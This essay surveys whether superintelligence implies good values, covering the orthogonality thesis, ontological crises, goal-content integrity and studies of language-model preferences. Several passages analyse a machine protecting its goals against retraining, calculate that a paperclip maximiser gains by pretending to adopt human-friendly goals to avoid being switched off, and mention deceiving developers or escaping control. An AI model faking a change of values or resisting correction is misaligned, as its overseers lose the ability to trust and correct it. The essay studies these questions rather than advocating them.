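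A machine could also behave well for reasons unrelated to moral truth. In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) consider three ways in which intelligence might lead to good behaviour: an agent might find that cooperation serves its goals, keep a benevolent disposition it already had, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They think that none of these would be enough, or likely to arise, unless designers worked to bring it about. The first is the least reassuring, since an agent that cooperates only to serve its goals has no reason to continue once cooperation stops serving them.

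### Parfit's man and the limits of intelligence

If some desires are irrational in themselves, a fully rational machine might give up its desire for paperclips for that reason alone. The usual example of such a desire comes from Parfit, who described an imaginary man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man's preference seems irrational to most people, and the argument's defenders think an obsession with paperclips is irrational in the same way.

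Parfit gives the man no false beliefs, however. He knows that an operation on Tuesday will hurt more than one on Wednesday, that he will be the one who suffers, and that Tuesday is only a name on a calendar. Being cleverer would not teach him anything more about his situation. If he is irrational, the fault is in what he wants. Bostrom can therefore allow that the man is irrational, because he lacks some sensitivity to "objective reason", without calling him unintelligent. A machine could also be intelligent but irrational in this way.

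Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that the man would be bad at planning too. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense with the same indifference. Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes, and is no longer in the future, she will be horrified and cancel. To go through with the surgery, she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and on Tuesday she will know all about them. Street describes her as at war with herself. Petersen concludes that she defeats her own plans by changing her goals twice a week.

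This is a good objection to Hortense, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser. Her plans fail because she wants one thing on Monday and another on Tuesday. A paperclip maximiser always wants paperclips, so it has no reason to work against its future self. Street also describes a being that really becomes calm about pain every Tuesday, and Petersen agrees that it could be consistently indifferent. Planning can expose inconsistency, but a goal can be consistent and still be pointless or terrible.

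### Why would a machine stop at its own goal?

Müller and Cannon object, as described earlier, that the case for AI risk uses two notions of intelligence. They argue that a machine would have to step back from its task to escape our control. A chess program that considers nothing beyond the board is harmless. It becomes dangerous only if it can work out that it would win more games with more computers, or with nobody around to unplug it. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of that reasoning would never go further and consider whether winning at chess is worthwhile.

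They imagine an improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, and list the thoughts it could have on the usual account. It can realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. But it apparently can't realise that winning by superior play is more honourable, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They find this restriction arbitrary.

Häggström thinks the machine could consider such thoughts without accepting them. To decide whether another goal is better than winning, it needs a standard for comparing goals. Until it changes its goal, its standard is the number of games it wins, and by that standard winning is usually the best goal. Dung makes the same point about paperclips. A superintelligence might give the best available answer to what it morally ought to do and have no motive to act on it.

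Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to follow orders, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. The example fits Häggström's view better than theirs, because the general never stops wanting to win the war. Their other example is an adult who lets a small child win at chess so that both enjoy the game. The adult gives up the goal of winning, but presumably cared about the child's enjoyment before the game.

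Still, people seem to change what they want most deeply, and Müller and Cannon think a machine with broader abilities could too. Dung replies that a machine's final goal may be comparable to our basic drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. (Hunger strikers are a near exception, since they override the drive even if they still feel it.) Dung also suggests that goals and reasoning may be more separate in machines than in humans.

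The biologist Patrik Lindenfors once raised a similar challenge, asking Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for that reason never had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal was to make paperclips until it found something worthier. He now admits that this reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a highly intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what his opponents dispute.

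Dung suggests that to break the deadlock, opponents of the orthogonality thesis would have to show that a mind can't acquire certain abilities unless it has certain goals. Railton's hypothesis comes closest to this, but nobody has shown that it applies to machines in general.

The two sides differ less in practice than in philosophy. Müller and Cannon accept that a very capable machine with only instrumental intelligence could do great damage, though they don't call it a superintelligence. Häggström accepts that the Moral Realism Tall Order might be true, and that this possibility lowers the risk of catastrophe. If someone puts that risk at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false, and sees a 20 per cent chance that it is true and makes us safe, their overall estimate falls to 8 per cent.

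### Gewirth's argument from consistency

A superintelligence might not need to discover any special moral facts if mere consistency required it to be moral. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to prove this in *Reason and Morality* (1978). As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* sets out his argument, any agent who acts for a purpose must accept each of these claims in turn:

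1. My freedom and well-being are necessary goods, because I can't achieve my purposes without them.
2. I must have freedom and well-being.
3. Others should not interfere with my having them.
4. I have a right to them.
5. Every agent has a right to them, because my only ground for claiming the right is that I am an agent.

An agent needs freedom and well-being whatever its purpose. A burglar needs them as much as a doctor does, and so would a machine that makes paperclips, if we count electricity and working memory as its well-being. An agent that accepts the conclusion but violates others' freedom and well-being contradicts itself. If the proof works, it applies to every superintelligence that acts for purposes, even one without sympathy or a human upbringing.

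The standard criticism is that my needing something doesn't imply that others should let me have it. A chess player needs her queen and will do everything she can to protect it, but she doesn't think her opponent has any duty or reason to spare it. In the same way, a machine could value its freedom and resist anyone who threatened it without making any claim about what they should do.

Gewirth answers that an agent who denies having the right must think it acceptable for others to take its freedom away, and no agent can think that about something it can't do without. But "acceptable" has two meanings here. The chess player doesn't accept losing her queen in the sense that she fights to prevent it, but she does accept that her opponent breaks no rule by taking it.

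Gewirth says that the rights are at first prudential, since the agent claims them only because of its own needs, and that they become moral when the agent extends them to everyone. This prudential starting point makes the extension less secure. If "others should not interfere" means only that interference would be bad for my purposes, consistency requires me to admit that my interference would be bad for other agents' purposes. A paperclip maximiser could admit this and still interfere.

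Gewirth's argument attracts people who want guarantees about AI. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, points out that no machine, however intelligent, can use only a ruler and compass to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, because mathematicians have proved it impossible. He hopes to limit advanced AI in the same way by turning Gewirth's argument into a formally verified proof. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, have since encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking proofs. A computer check can't show that a reasonable agent has to accept the argument's assumptions, and the same is true of the computer check of Gödel's proof of God's existence.

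Even a perfect proof of Gewirth's principle would restrain a machine less than Kornai's comparison with geometry suggests. The proof would make it inconsistent to ignore other agents' rights, but not impossible, as squaring the circle is. Kornai acknowledges that people live with contradictions all the time and suffer only mildly for it. He also worries that a superintelligence might not recognise us as agents to whom the principle applies, just as humans have often failed to recognise one another.

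### Petersen's route through learned goals

Petersen accepts much of Bostrom's picture but argues that it supports a more hopeful conclusion. He begins with how hard it is to define a paperclip. Does a staple count, or a clip 20 nanometres long, or a clip made when nobody has any paper left to use it on? Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so a machine with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal is.

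Petersen tries to explain how a machine could learn its final goal, which sounds impossible. Learning means correcting mistakes, and any standard the machine used to correct its final goal would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen proposes using coherence as the standard. The machine looks for the version of its goal that fits best with everything else it believes and wants, much as a person who vaguely wants to be happy works out over the years what that involves.

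Petersen recognises that this is not yet ethics. He cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who responded to Christine Korsgaard's related argument by objecting that a perfectly coherent Caligula could try to maximise suffering. Petersen therefore adds a claim about identity. Because software can copy itself, split and merge, an intelligent program would see no sharp line between its future self and a separate descendant that continues its project. It would also see its designers as earlier stages of that project, and so would take their intentions as evidence of what its goal is. It would then realise that they wanted paperclips people could use. Since there is no sharp line between the designers' goals and other people's either, it would end up trying to reconcile everyone's goals, which Petersen suggests may be just what ethical reasoning is.

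The first part of this argument is more convincing. A machine that was unsure what its designers meant by "paperclip", and wanted to find out, would have good reason to study their intentions. But it would have to want the goal they intended. Evolution shaped us to have descendants, and we understand this quite well, yet people who use contraception don't feel they have misunderstood their own goals.

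The lack of a sharp line between two things also doesn't make them the same. There is no sharp line between day and night, but noon is still different from midnight. Similarly, there may be no exact boundary between a program and its copies, but the program is still clearly distinct from a fisherman in Peru.

Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. He describes each step of his argument as plausible but the whole chain as much less so. Six steps, each about 82 per cent likely given the ones before, would produce that figure. He also allows that a machine with a simple goal, such as making copies of one precisely specified clip, might have nothing to learn, and then his argument would not apply to it.

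### Moral truths we might not like

Moral realism doesn't justify assuming that a superintelligence would discover a familiar morality, although people who hope it would discover morality usually assume this. If moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, they may differ from what even humane and thoughtful people believe.

Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells us to produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A superintelligence that acted on it would turn all available matter into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which Bostrom calls "hedonium". Human brains are unlikely to be that arrangement, so the machine would kill us and turn our atoms into hedonium. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which we keep the Milky Way and the other hundred billion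 or so galaxies become hedonium. But a machine that strictly followed the theory would consider it a terrible waste to leave our galaxy to us.

Other possible discoveries are just as unwelcome. Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence might accept some existing arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they add that extinction need not involve harming anyone. Kornai imagines machines that decide on moral grounds to start over with a single family, like Noah's. Oxford University Press raises the possibility that superintelligences will find a cosmic purpose, or a God, to whom humans are irrelevant, in which case even machines built to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside.

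Some realists say that if killing us really were right, we should not object, and Dung agrees that we probably ought not to resist. Others will take the conclusion that killing us is right as evidence against the theory that led to it. Most people are more confident that killing everyone would be wrong than they are in any general theory of pleasure, so they can reasonably reject hedonistic utilitarianism. A superintelligence might reason the same way, but only if it gave our intuition similar weight.

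Price and Vold, in *Living with artificial intelligence*, say that for safety's sake we want machines to be ethically as well as cognitively superhuman, and ask whether such machines would have to police human values. A machine could only be ethically superhuman if it sometimes disagreed with us. It would disagree even with some of the best human moralists, because they disagree with one another, for example about whether we may kill one person to save five. If that question has a true answer, a superintelligence that knew it would contradict many very able people.

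We also couldn't reliably pick out the moralists it would agree with. Aristotle was among the ablest thinkers of the ancient world, and he defended slavery. If there are moral truths and slavery is as bad as we now believe, an Athenian who expected a superior mind to share Aristotle's ethics would have been wrong. We may have moral blind spots that will be just as obvious to people in the future.

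The best human moralists are a more promising guide when they reach the same judgement from very different theories, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. If moral realism is true, they may agree because they have all seen the same truth. But a shared human dread of pain could explain their agreement equally well, and a machine need not have that dread.

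## Do goals stay fixed as a mind becomes more capable?

A machine's goals could change even if it finds no moral truths. As it learns more, it may have to reinterpret what its goals refer to, and competition may favour machines with certain goals. But it would have a reason to resist such changes.

### Between fixed and independent

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor defends a position between Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and the claim that intelligence determines goals. Bostrom's thesis may cover only which combinations of intelligence and goal are possible, not which are natural, so she focuses on Arbital's stronger claim and restates it in terms of computer code. In her restatement, the code for an intelligent agent should be about as long as the code for its intelligence plus the code for its goal, so no goal fits intelligence better than another whose code is the same length.

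Taylor calls the opposite extreme the diagonality thesis, the claim that final goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases. She rejects both extremes. Her "obliqueness thesis" is that greater intelligence tends to change an agent's values but doesn't lead every agent to the same ones.

Her main reason is that minds don't seem to divide neatly into beliefs that improve with thought and values that stay the same. Behaviour alone doesn't show which is which. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain and rates getting wet as a loss of 5 points, while Ben puts the chance at 20 per cent and the loss at 10 points. Each has an expected loss of 2 points, so they will make the same decision about carrying an umbrella, however heavy it is. We could offer them bets on rain, but this would reveal their forecasts only if they valued the winnings equally in wet and dry weather.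 Still, Ana may have a definite forecast and dislike of rain even if we can't infer either from her behaviour. Taylor puts more weight on the argument that agents tend to remove inconsistencies, such as circular preferences, as they become more intelligent.

Taylor's model of a mind that improves by thinking is logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which computer programs bet on the statements, a theorem prover settles the bets it can, and the prices serve as probabilities. The axioms leave some statements undecided, and different markets can end up with different prices for these. But the prices still move over time, as programs profit from conflicts between the prices of related statements. She suggests that if some statements were about how good an outcome is, thinking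 would change the mind's values in the same way, without fully determining them.

Thinking can also change what people say they want. Suppose someone would refuse a coin toss that would win her $110 or lose her $100, however rich she was. If she values money in the consistent way that expected utility theory requires, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 on a coin toss that could win her a billion. On learning this, she may decide to be less cautious about small bets. A defender of fixed values can reply that she always wanted security and has only learned which bets provide it. This reply would be more convincing if we could say beforehand exactly what her constant goal was, but for most people we can't.

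The obliqueness thesis also doesn't specify how much values change. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence and values are 3 degrees apart, a much smaller angle than Aaronson's "pretty large" one, but she isn't sure what question she is answering. One reader replied that unless all superintelligences end up with the same values, it matters as much as ever which values we give them.

### When a goal refers to something that isn't there

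Taylor also argues that intelligence changes values by changing an agent's ontology, the things and categories it uses to describe the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines a machine that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. If the machine adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer know how to apply its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can plan.

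Many changes of ontology are harmless. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, an essay about the same problem, said that learning apples were made of atoms had not made them difficult to eat. Each apple in the old description corresponds to a collection of atoms in the new one, so someone who wants apples still knows what to look for. A goal becomes unclear when several things in the new description could correspond to its original object, or when nothing does.

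A machine's designers might tell it to protect souls. At first, it believes that every living human has one soul, which feels, remembers and makes choices, and that nothing else has one. It then learns a physics that explains everything people do without mentioning souls. It could conclude that no possible future contains souls, which would make all futures equally good. Or it could keep a one-in-a-million probability that souls exist. Its choices would affect its goal only if souls exist, so it would keep acting as if it were certain that they do.

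It could also look for something in the new physics that does the job of a soul, but the candidates disagree about whom to protect:

| What "soul" now means | A patient who will never regain consciousness | A pig | A software copy of a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living human body | Protect | Ignore | Ignore |
| A capacity to feel | Ignore | Protect | Protect only if software can feel |
| A person's memories and character | Protect only if they survive in the brain | Ignore | Protect |

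The machine can't use its old goal to choose a new definition of "soul", because that goal only ranks futures by how well they protect souls. A rule such as "choose the definition that lets you protect the most souls" would favour the loosest definition, perhaps one that gave every ant a soul. The machine could ask its designers what they meant, but they believed in souls too, so they may never have considered what it should protect instead.

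Another option is to use the new physics for predictions and the old categories for judging outcomes. According to *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, people do roughly this. We keep our everyday picture of the world and consult physics only in special circumstances, so we can try to avoid pain without deciding which arrangements of particles count as pain. The machine could do the same until it met something the old categories didn't cover, such as the software copy.

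De Blanc looked for a mechanical way to translate goals. He represents each ontology as a set of states, with rules for what the agent observes in each state and how its actions lead from one to another. A computer then searches for the translation that lets each model imitate the other as closely as possible. A new state may correspond to several old ones, so its utility is an average:

new utility(new state) = Σ P(old state | new state) × old utility(old state)

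He tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares, then learns that it has five. The computer matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and the new middle square about equally with the two old middle squares. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as most people would expect. But if it had originally wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give that square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, so the agent would place some value on a square it hadn't known existed.

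Even the original case is somewhat ambiguous, because the right-hand end of the four-square corridor is also the square three steps from the left-hand end, and in the longer corridor these are different places. De Blanc thinks choosing the second would be a bit of a stretch, but the agent's goal doesn't rule it out. He also describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large ontologies. The method matches things by their role in the agent's predictions, so if souls had no observable effects even in the old ontology, nothing in the new physics would match them better than anything else.

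Designers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own observations, as in AIXI, since these stay the same when the agent's theories change. De Blanc rejects this because, as with the paperclip camera described earlier, a reward signal is only a substitute for the result we want. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes giving the machine a specification to match against whatever model of the world it learns. The designers then have to get the specification right. For example, "Protect whatever feels, remembers and chooses" leaves unclear whether to protect something that feels but doesn't remember.

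An ontological crisis can therefore change a goal without making it better. The soul-protecting machine might start protecting pigs or stop protecting unconscious patients, and thoughtful people disagree about whether either change would be an improvement.

### What competition would favour

The philosopher Nick Land thinks that values shift towards treating intelligence as the ultimate end. He starts from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's list of subgoals that help with almost any goal, such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources. In a 2013 essay, which Malcolm Pollack quotes in his blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that final goals in nature have only ever arisen as exaggerations of instrumental ones. Eating, for example, began as a way to stay alive, and people now cross a city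 for a particular dessert. Land regards intelligence as the greatest of these drives because it improves an agent's ability to do everything else.

Pollack finds Land's claim about the origin of values plausible, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Someone who chooses a calorie-free dessert wants sweetness for its own sake rather than for survival. If useful things can become ends in themselves, evolution could produce as many ends as there are useful things, and some of those ends will work against survival.

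*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted in April 2026, supports the same view with an argument from competition. It predicts that paperclip maximisers would lose to machines that value intelligence for its own sake. Even a small advantage would matter if the competition lasted long enough. If two populations of machines start out equal and one grows 1 per cent faster in each generation, it will be 2.7 times as large as the other after 100 generations and about 21,000 times as large after 1,000.

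The post also argues that intelligence makes goals broader. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley, for instance, has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe. This example is fair evidence that an evolved urge can grow into something very different, but people also use their intelligence to satisfy urges that have changed little, as when they make better desserts.

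However, competition selects machines for their behaviour, and a paperclip maximiser that plans ahead could spend all its resources on growth until it had no rivals left. Until then, it would behave almost exactly like a machine that wanted growth for its own sake, so competition would have little chance to eliminate it. The post's reply is that the goal must also survive the machine's reflection on it and repeated changes in the machine's ontology. This is a reasonable doubt about whether the goal would last, but it doesn't rely on competition.

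Competition might also end early. A paperclip maximiser that started out 1,000 times as large as its faster-growing rival would still be about 370 times as large after 100 generations, and by then it might have taken control of everything. The post says this is possible, but that the winner would still have to repair itself, watch for new threats and police its own descendants. It would need intelligence to do this, but it wouldn't have to value intelligence for its own sake.

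A commenter on the post doubts that competition favours intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful. The commenter argues that where small programs can easily replicate and copy useful parts from each other, huge numbers of simple ones might beat a few brilliant ones. The post's author replies that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

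*The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a paper from August 2026, also argues that selection shapes values but predicts something different about AI. Living things die unless they take in food and repair themselves, so evolution has given them internal mechanisms that steer them away from danger. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that could poison it. Competition for scarce resources also gave animals a drive to dominate their rivals. But people select AI systems for usefulness, so the paper predicts that language models will lack these drives, absorb human values from the text they learn from, and be submissive and even sycophantic.

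The two predictions differ mainly because they assume different kinds of selection. If customers choose between systems, they will favour the ones that serve them better. If systems copy themselves and compete for computers, the ones that are good at getting them will spread. The first situation could turn into the second. For example, businesses might come to prefer systems that keep themselves running without supervision, and such systems would be both more useful and better at surviving.

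Neither prediction describes a mind with the values of the people we most admire. Bostrom's list of values that people associate with wisdom includes scientific curiosity, concern for others, humility and giving up material possessions. The winner of Land's competition would have the curiosity, but it would try to acquire as much as possible and care about others only when that helped it. The April post says that its argument doesn't imply any love for humans. A system selected to please customers would seem kinder, but we admire Socrates partly because he told people things they didn't want to hear.

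### Why a planner would protect its goals

Bostrom gives a reason to expect goals to stay the same. An agent that wants many paperclips to exist in ten years will probably get more of them if it still wants them then, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to that goal. He calls this "goal-content integrity" and applies it only to final goals, not instrumental ones. For software, he considers it even more basic than self-preservation. A paperclip maximiser could, for example, accept its own deletion if a thousand copies carried on its work.

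Whether an agent protects its goals in this way depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose a machine could replace its paperclip goal with the goal of merely existing, which takes no effort. If it judges the change by the goal it would have afterwards, it will foresee perfect success and make the switch, but if it judges by its present goal, it will foresee very few paperclips and refuse. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalised this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and concluded that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. Hibbard also argues that, under some usual assumptions, agents will choose not to modify their utility functions.

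In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he opposes killing and knows the pill would lead him to kill. Land objects that this case is too easy, since Gandhi can see in advance what the pill would do. Land imagines a different pill, which would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he could understand only after taking it. To Land, refusing this pill means putting one's present values above thought itself.

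A paperclip maximiser should risk losing its goal if doing so raises the number of paperclips it expects to make. Suppose it expects to make 1 million paperclips, and an upgrade would multiply its output by ten but carry a 20 per cent chance that it would stop caring about paperclips and make none. The upgrade raises its expected output to 8 million, so it should accept. If it gets ten such offers in a row, it should accept each one for as long as it still wants paperclips. The chance that it still wants them at the end is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A machine can therefore value its present goal above everything else and still take risks that will probably destroy that goal. It would do better to wait for a safer upgrade, but it may not be able to if its rivals are upgrading too.

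Bostrom also describes situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. It might delete part of a complicated goal if that part takes up a lot of storage and will hardly ever affect a decision. It may want to have certain values, as a person may want to become more compassionate. It may also want to satisfy other agents who care what its goals are. If others can inspect its goals, it may gain from adopting ones that make it trustworthy, such as keeping promises for their own sake.

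The need for trust could even lead a machine to care about people. Suppose a paperclip maximiser would make 9 million paperclips if people left it alone, but there is a 90 per cent chance that they will fear it and switch it off before it makes any, so it can expect to make only 0.9 million. If it rewrote its goal to give equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the rest of humanity, it might make only 3 million, but the chance of being switched off might fall to 10 per cent. Its expected output would then rise to 2.7 million, so the change is worthwhile even by its original goal. Afterwards it would care about people for their own sake, and would have no reason to change back if they lost the power to switch it off. But this works only if people can check that the change is real. If they can't, the machine could pretend to have changed, gain the same trust and expect to make 8.1 million.

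People are more relaxed about changes to their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child for its own sake even though they may not yet. He suggests that we often let our values drift because we don't know precisely what they are.

A machine might not know its goals either, or might have no settled goals. Suppose a system puts honesty first when it writes reports and kindness first when it comforts people, and has no rule for cases that involve both. It could preserve its values by keeping both tendencies and the conflict between them, or by settling the conflict in favour of one, and Bostrom's argument doesn't determine which. The argument is still relevant to such a system because, even without settled goals, both tendencies would give it a reason to resist a change that made it dishonest and cruel.

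An ontological crisis can create the same uncertainty for an agent whose goal used to be clear. The soul-protecting machine may be determined to keep its goal and still not know which row of the table counts as keeping it. Bostrom mentions in a footnote that an agent might need to translate its goal into a new ontology, and he describes this as a change in how the agent represents its goal. That description is accurate for a goal about apples but not for one about souls.

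### When could a machine protect its goals?

Training and competition could shape a machine's goals early on, and the machine could then preserve those goals. The goals it ends up with therefore depend partly on when it becomes able to protect them. A system at the start of training has no plans and can't stop its developers from altering it. Later it may grasp the fairly simple idea that further training could change its goals, but still be unable to prevent this. To prevent it, the system might have to deceive its developers, escape their control, or work out how to build a more capable successor with the same goals. Building such a successor could be as hard for the machine as giving an AI system the right goals is for us.

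A 15-year-old who fixed her values for life would know far more about the world at 40, but would use all that knowledge to serve the ideals she had at 15. Similarly, a machine that gained control over its goals early could become a superintelligence with the goals of a much less capable mind. If it gained control late, reflection, changes in its ontology and competition would have had longer to alter its goals. We can't learn which is more likely from the lives of brilliant people, because people like Newton and von Neumann could not fix their values.

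A machine that can protect its own goals may still have no influence over the machine that replaces it. If a company trains the next model from scratch, that model doesn't inherit the old one's goals. Developers can then keep changing the goals of each new generation, until a model becomes able to choose its successor's goals.

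## What do present AI systems show about capability and values?

Companies have released hundreds of language models, some far more capable than others, so we can check whether the more capable ones have more similar views and whether capable humans share them. A company usually trains a model in two stages. First, in pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Then the company rewards the kinds of answers it wants, which turns the model into a helpful assistant. Either stage could shape a model's values, so even if more capable models have better values, their capability may not be the reason.

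Researchers use rough measures of a model's ability, such as its exam results or its number of parameters (the numerical settings that training adjusts). They use "values" to mean patterns in what a model says or chooses, whether or not it has settled goals.

### Choices between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They put each pair to the models in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then looked for the utilities that best predicted each model's choices. In their method, each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², because models don't always give the same answer twice:

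P(model chooses x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average utility of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues measured ability by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic subjects. The higher a model scored, the better a single set of utilities predicted its choices. Higher-scoring models also had fewer contradictory preferences. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of all groups of three outcomes, but the largest models had them in fewer than 1 per cent.

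The more capable models also agreed more with each other, even when different companies had built them. This is probably the best evidence that values converge as capability increases. However, few people would call some of these values wise. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to gaining power by force, which is reassuring. They were also more opposed to having their preferences reversed in future, as we would expect from Bostrom's argument about goal protection, although a model that dislikes a description of such a change may not resist the change itself.

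Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the models give similar answers because companies pre-train them on much of the same text. If 20 students learn from one textbook, the best students will give the most similar answers, even where the book is wrong, because they remember it most accurately.

### When the task changes

Mazeika and colleagues found that translating or rephrasing their questions made little difference. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task instead. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, they had five models choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the models' answers to the same question asked on its own.

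The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed, since models nearly always preferred saving a life to receiving money, and receiving money to being in debt. The average correlation between the rankings in two contexts was 0.96. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least two of the contexts. The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed even more. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so a claim such as "this model values one life as much as ten others" may be true only for the task used to test it.

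When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

Random variation doesn't explain these shifts. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries on qualities such as beauty and democracy. For one model, changing the context made a significant difference in 37 per cent of the cases they checked, compared with 10 per cent for rephrasing the question and 5 per cent for adjusting how random the model's answers were. Chance alone would produce a rate of about 5 per cent.

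Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context of the five models, and the smallest model was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result hints that greater ability doesn't make a model's values more fixed. It may instead make the model better at detecting what readers of a school essay or a Reddit post expect. Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a new context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user wants. People also express different views in a newspaper than among friends, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values.

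Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested consistency in another way. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote three worse and three better variations of each, forming a seven-step ladder. A ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it. A model that prefers the weak drug to a new museum should also prefer the cure to the museum. They compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, and counted a model as consistent on a ladder and statement if it chose each step at least as often as every worse step.

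On average, the models passed this test only 59.5 per cent of the time. They did know which steps were better, because when they had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the better one about 97 per cent of the time. Size didn't reliably help. These are the results for three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, from smallest to largest:

| Version | Without time to reason | With time to reason |
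|---|---|---|
| Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% |

This seems to contradict the finding that preferences become more coherent with ability, but the test is strict. A model fails if it chooses a better step 48 per cent of the time and a worse one 50 per cent of the time, even if all its other choices are in order, and most models did broadly follow the ladders. The test is also lenient in one way, because a model passes if it chooses every step equally often. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 80.1 per cent, but its choices varied unusually little from step to step, which may have raised its score. Companies also often train small models on the answers of larger ones, so some of a small model's consistency can come from the larger model. More capable models contradict themselves less on a fixed list of outcomes, but it is much less certain that they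 have more coherent values in general.

### Moral dilemmas

Coherent values can still be bad ones, so other researchers have compared models' moral judgements with those of humans. In an online project called the Moral Machine, people from around the world made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) put thousands of similar dilemmas to 75 versions of language models with between 270 million and about a trillion parameters.

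The dilemmas varied nine factors, such as how many people were in danger, how old they were and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto calculated how much weight each model gave to every factor, then measured its distance from the average human:

D = √Σ(model's weight − human weight)²

A model that weighed all nine factors exactly as people do would have a distance of 0. Larger models were closer to people. Distance was roughly proportional to (number of parameters)^−0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters was about 21 per cent closer. At that rate, halving the distance would require a model about 1,000 times as large. Size accounted for half of the variation between models on a logarithmic scale.

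An earlier study, Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto's *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found the same pattern within Meta's Llama models. Those with 70 billion parameters had distances of 0.7 to 0.8, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 for those with 1 to 3 billion. Some model families included exceptions, which suggests that design and training also matter.

These studies compared models with the average participant, who wasn't necessarily wise or especially intelligent. Participants tended to spare people of high social status over people of low status, for example, so a model that ignored status would count as further from human judgement, even though many of us would think its judgement was better. Using gifted participants instead might not change the results much, since intelligence hardly predicted how people judged the trolley dilemmas described earlier. Takemoto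 therefore has good evidence that larger models reproduce ordinary moral reactions more accurately, but this doesn't show whether they are moving towards the morality of brilliant people or towards moral truth.

### Questions that divide philosophers

Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes a more direct comparison with able humans. David Freeborn, a philosopher in London, gave several models the questions that philosophers answered in the 2020 survey. The models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn had expected more disagreement, because companies market models such as Claude and Grok as ideologically different. The models also favoured vegetarianism or veganism over eating meat, and their answers resembled the views of effective altruists and of people who treat Bayes' rule as the standard of good reasoning.

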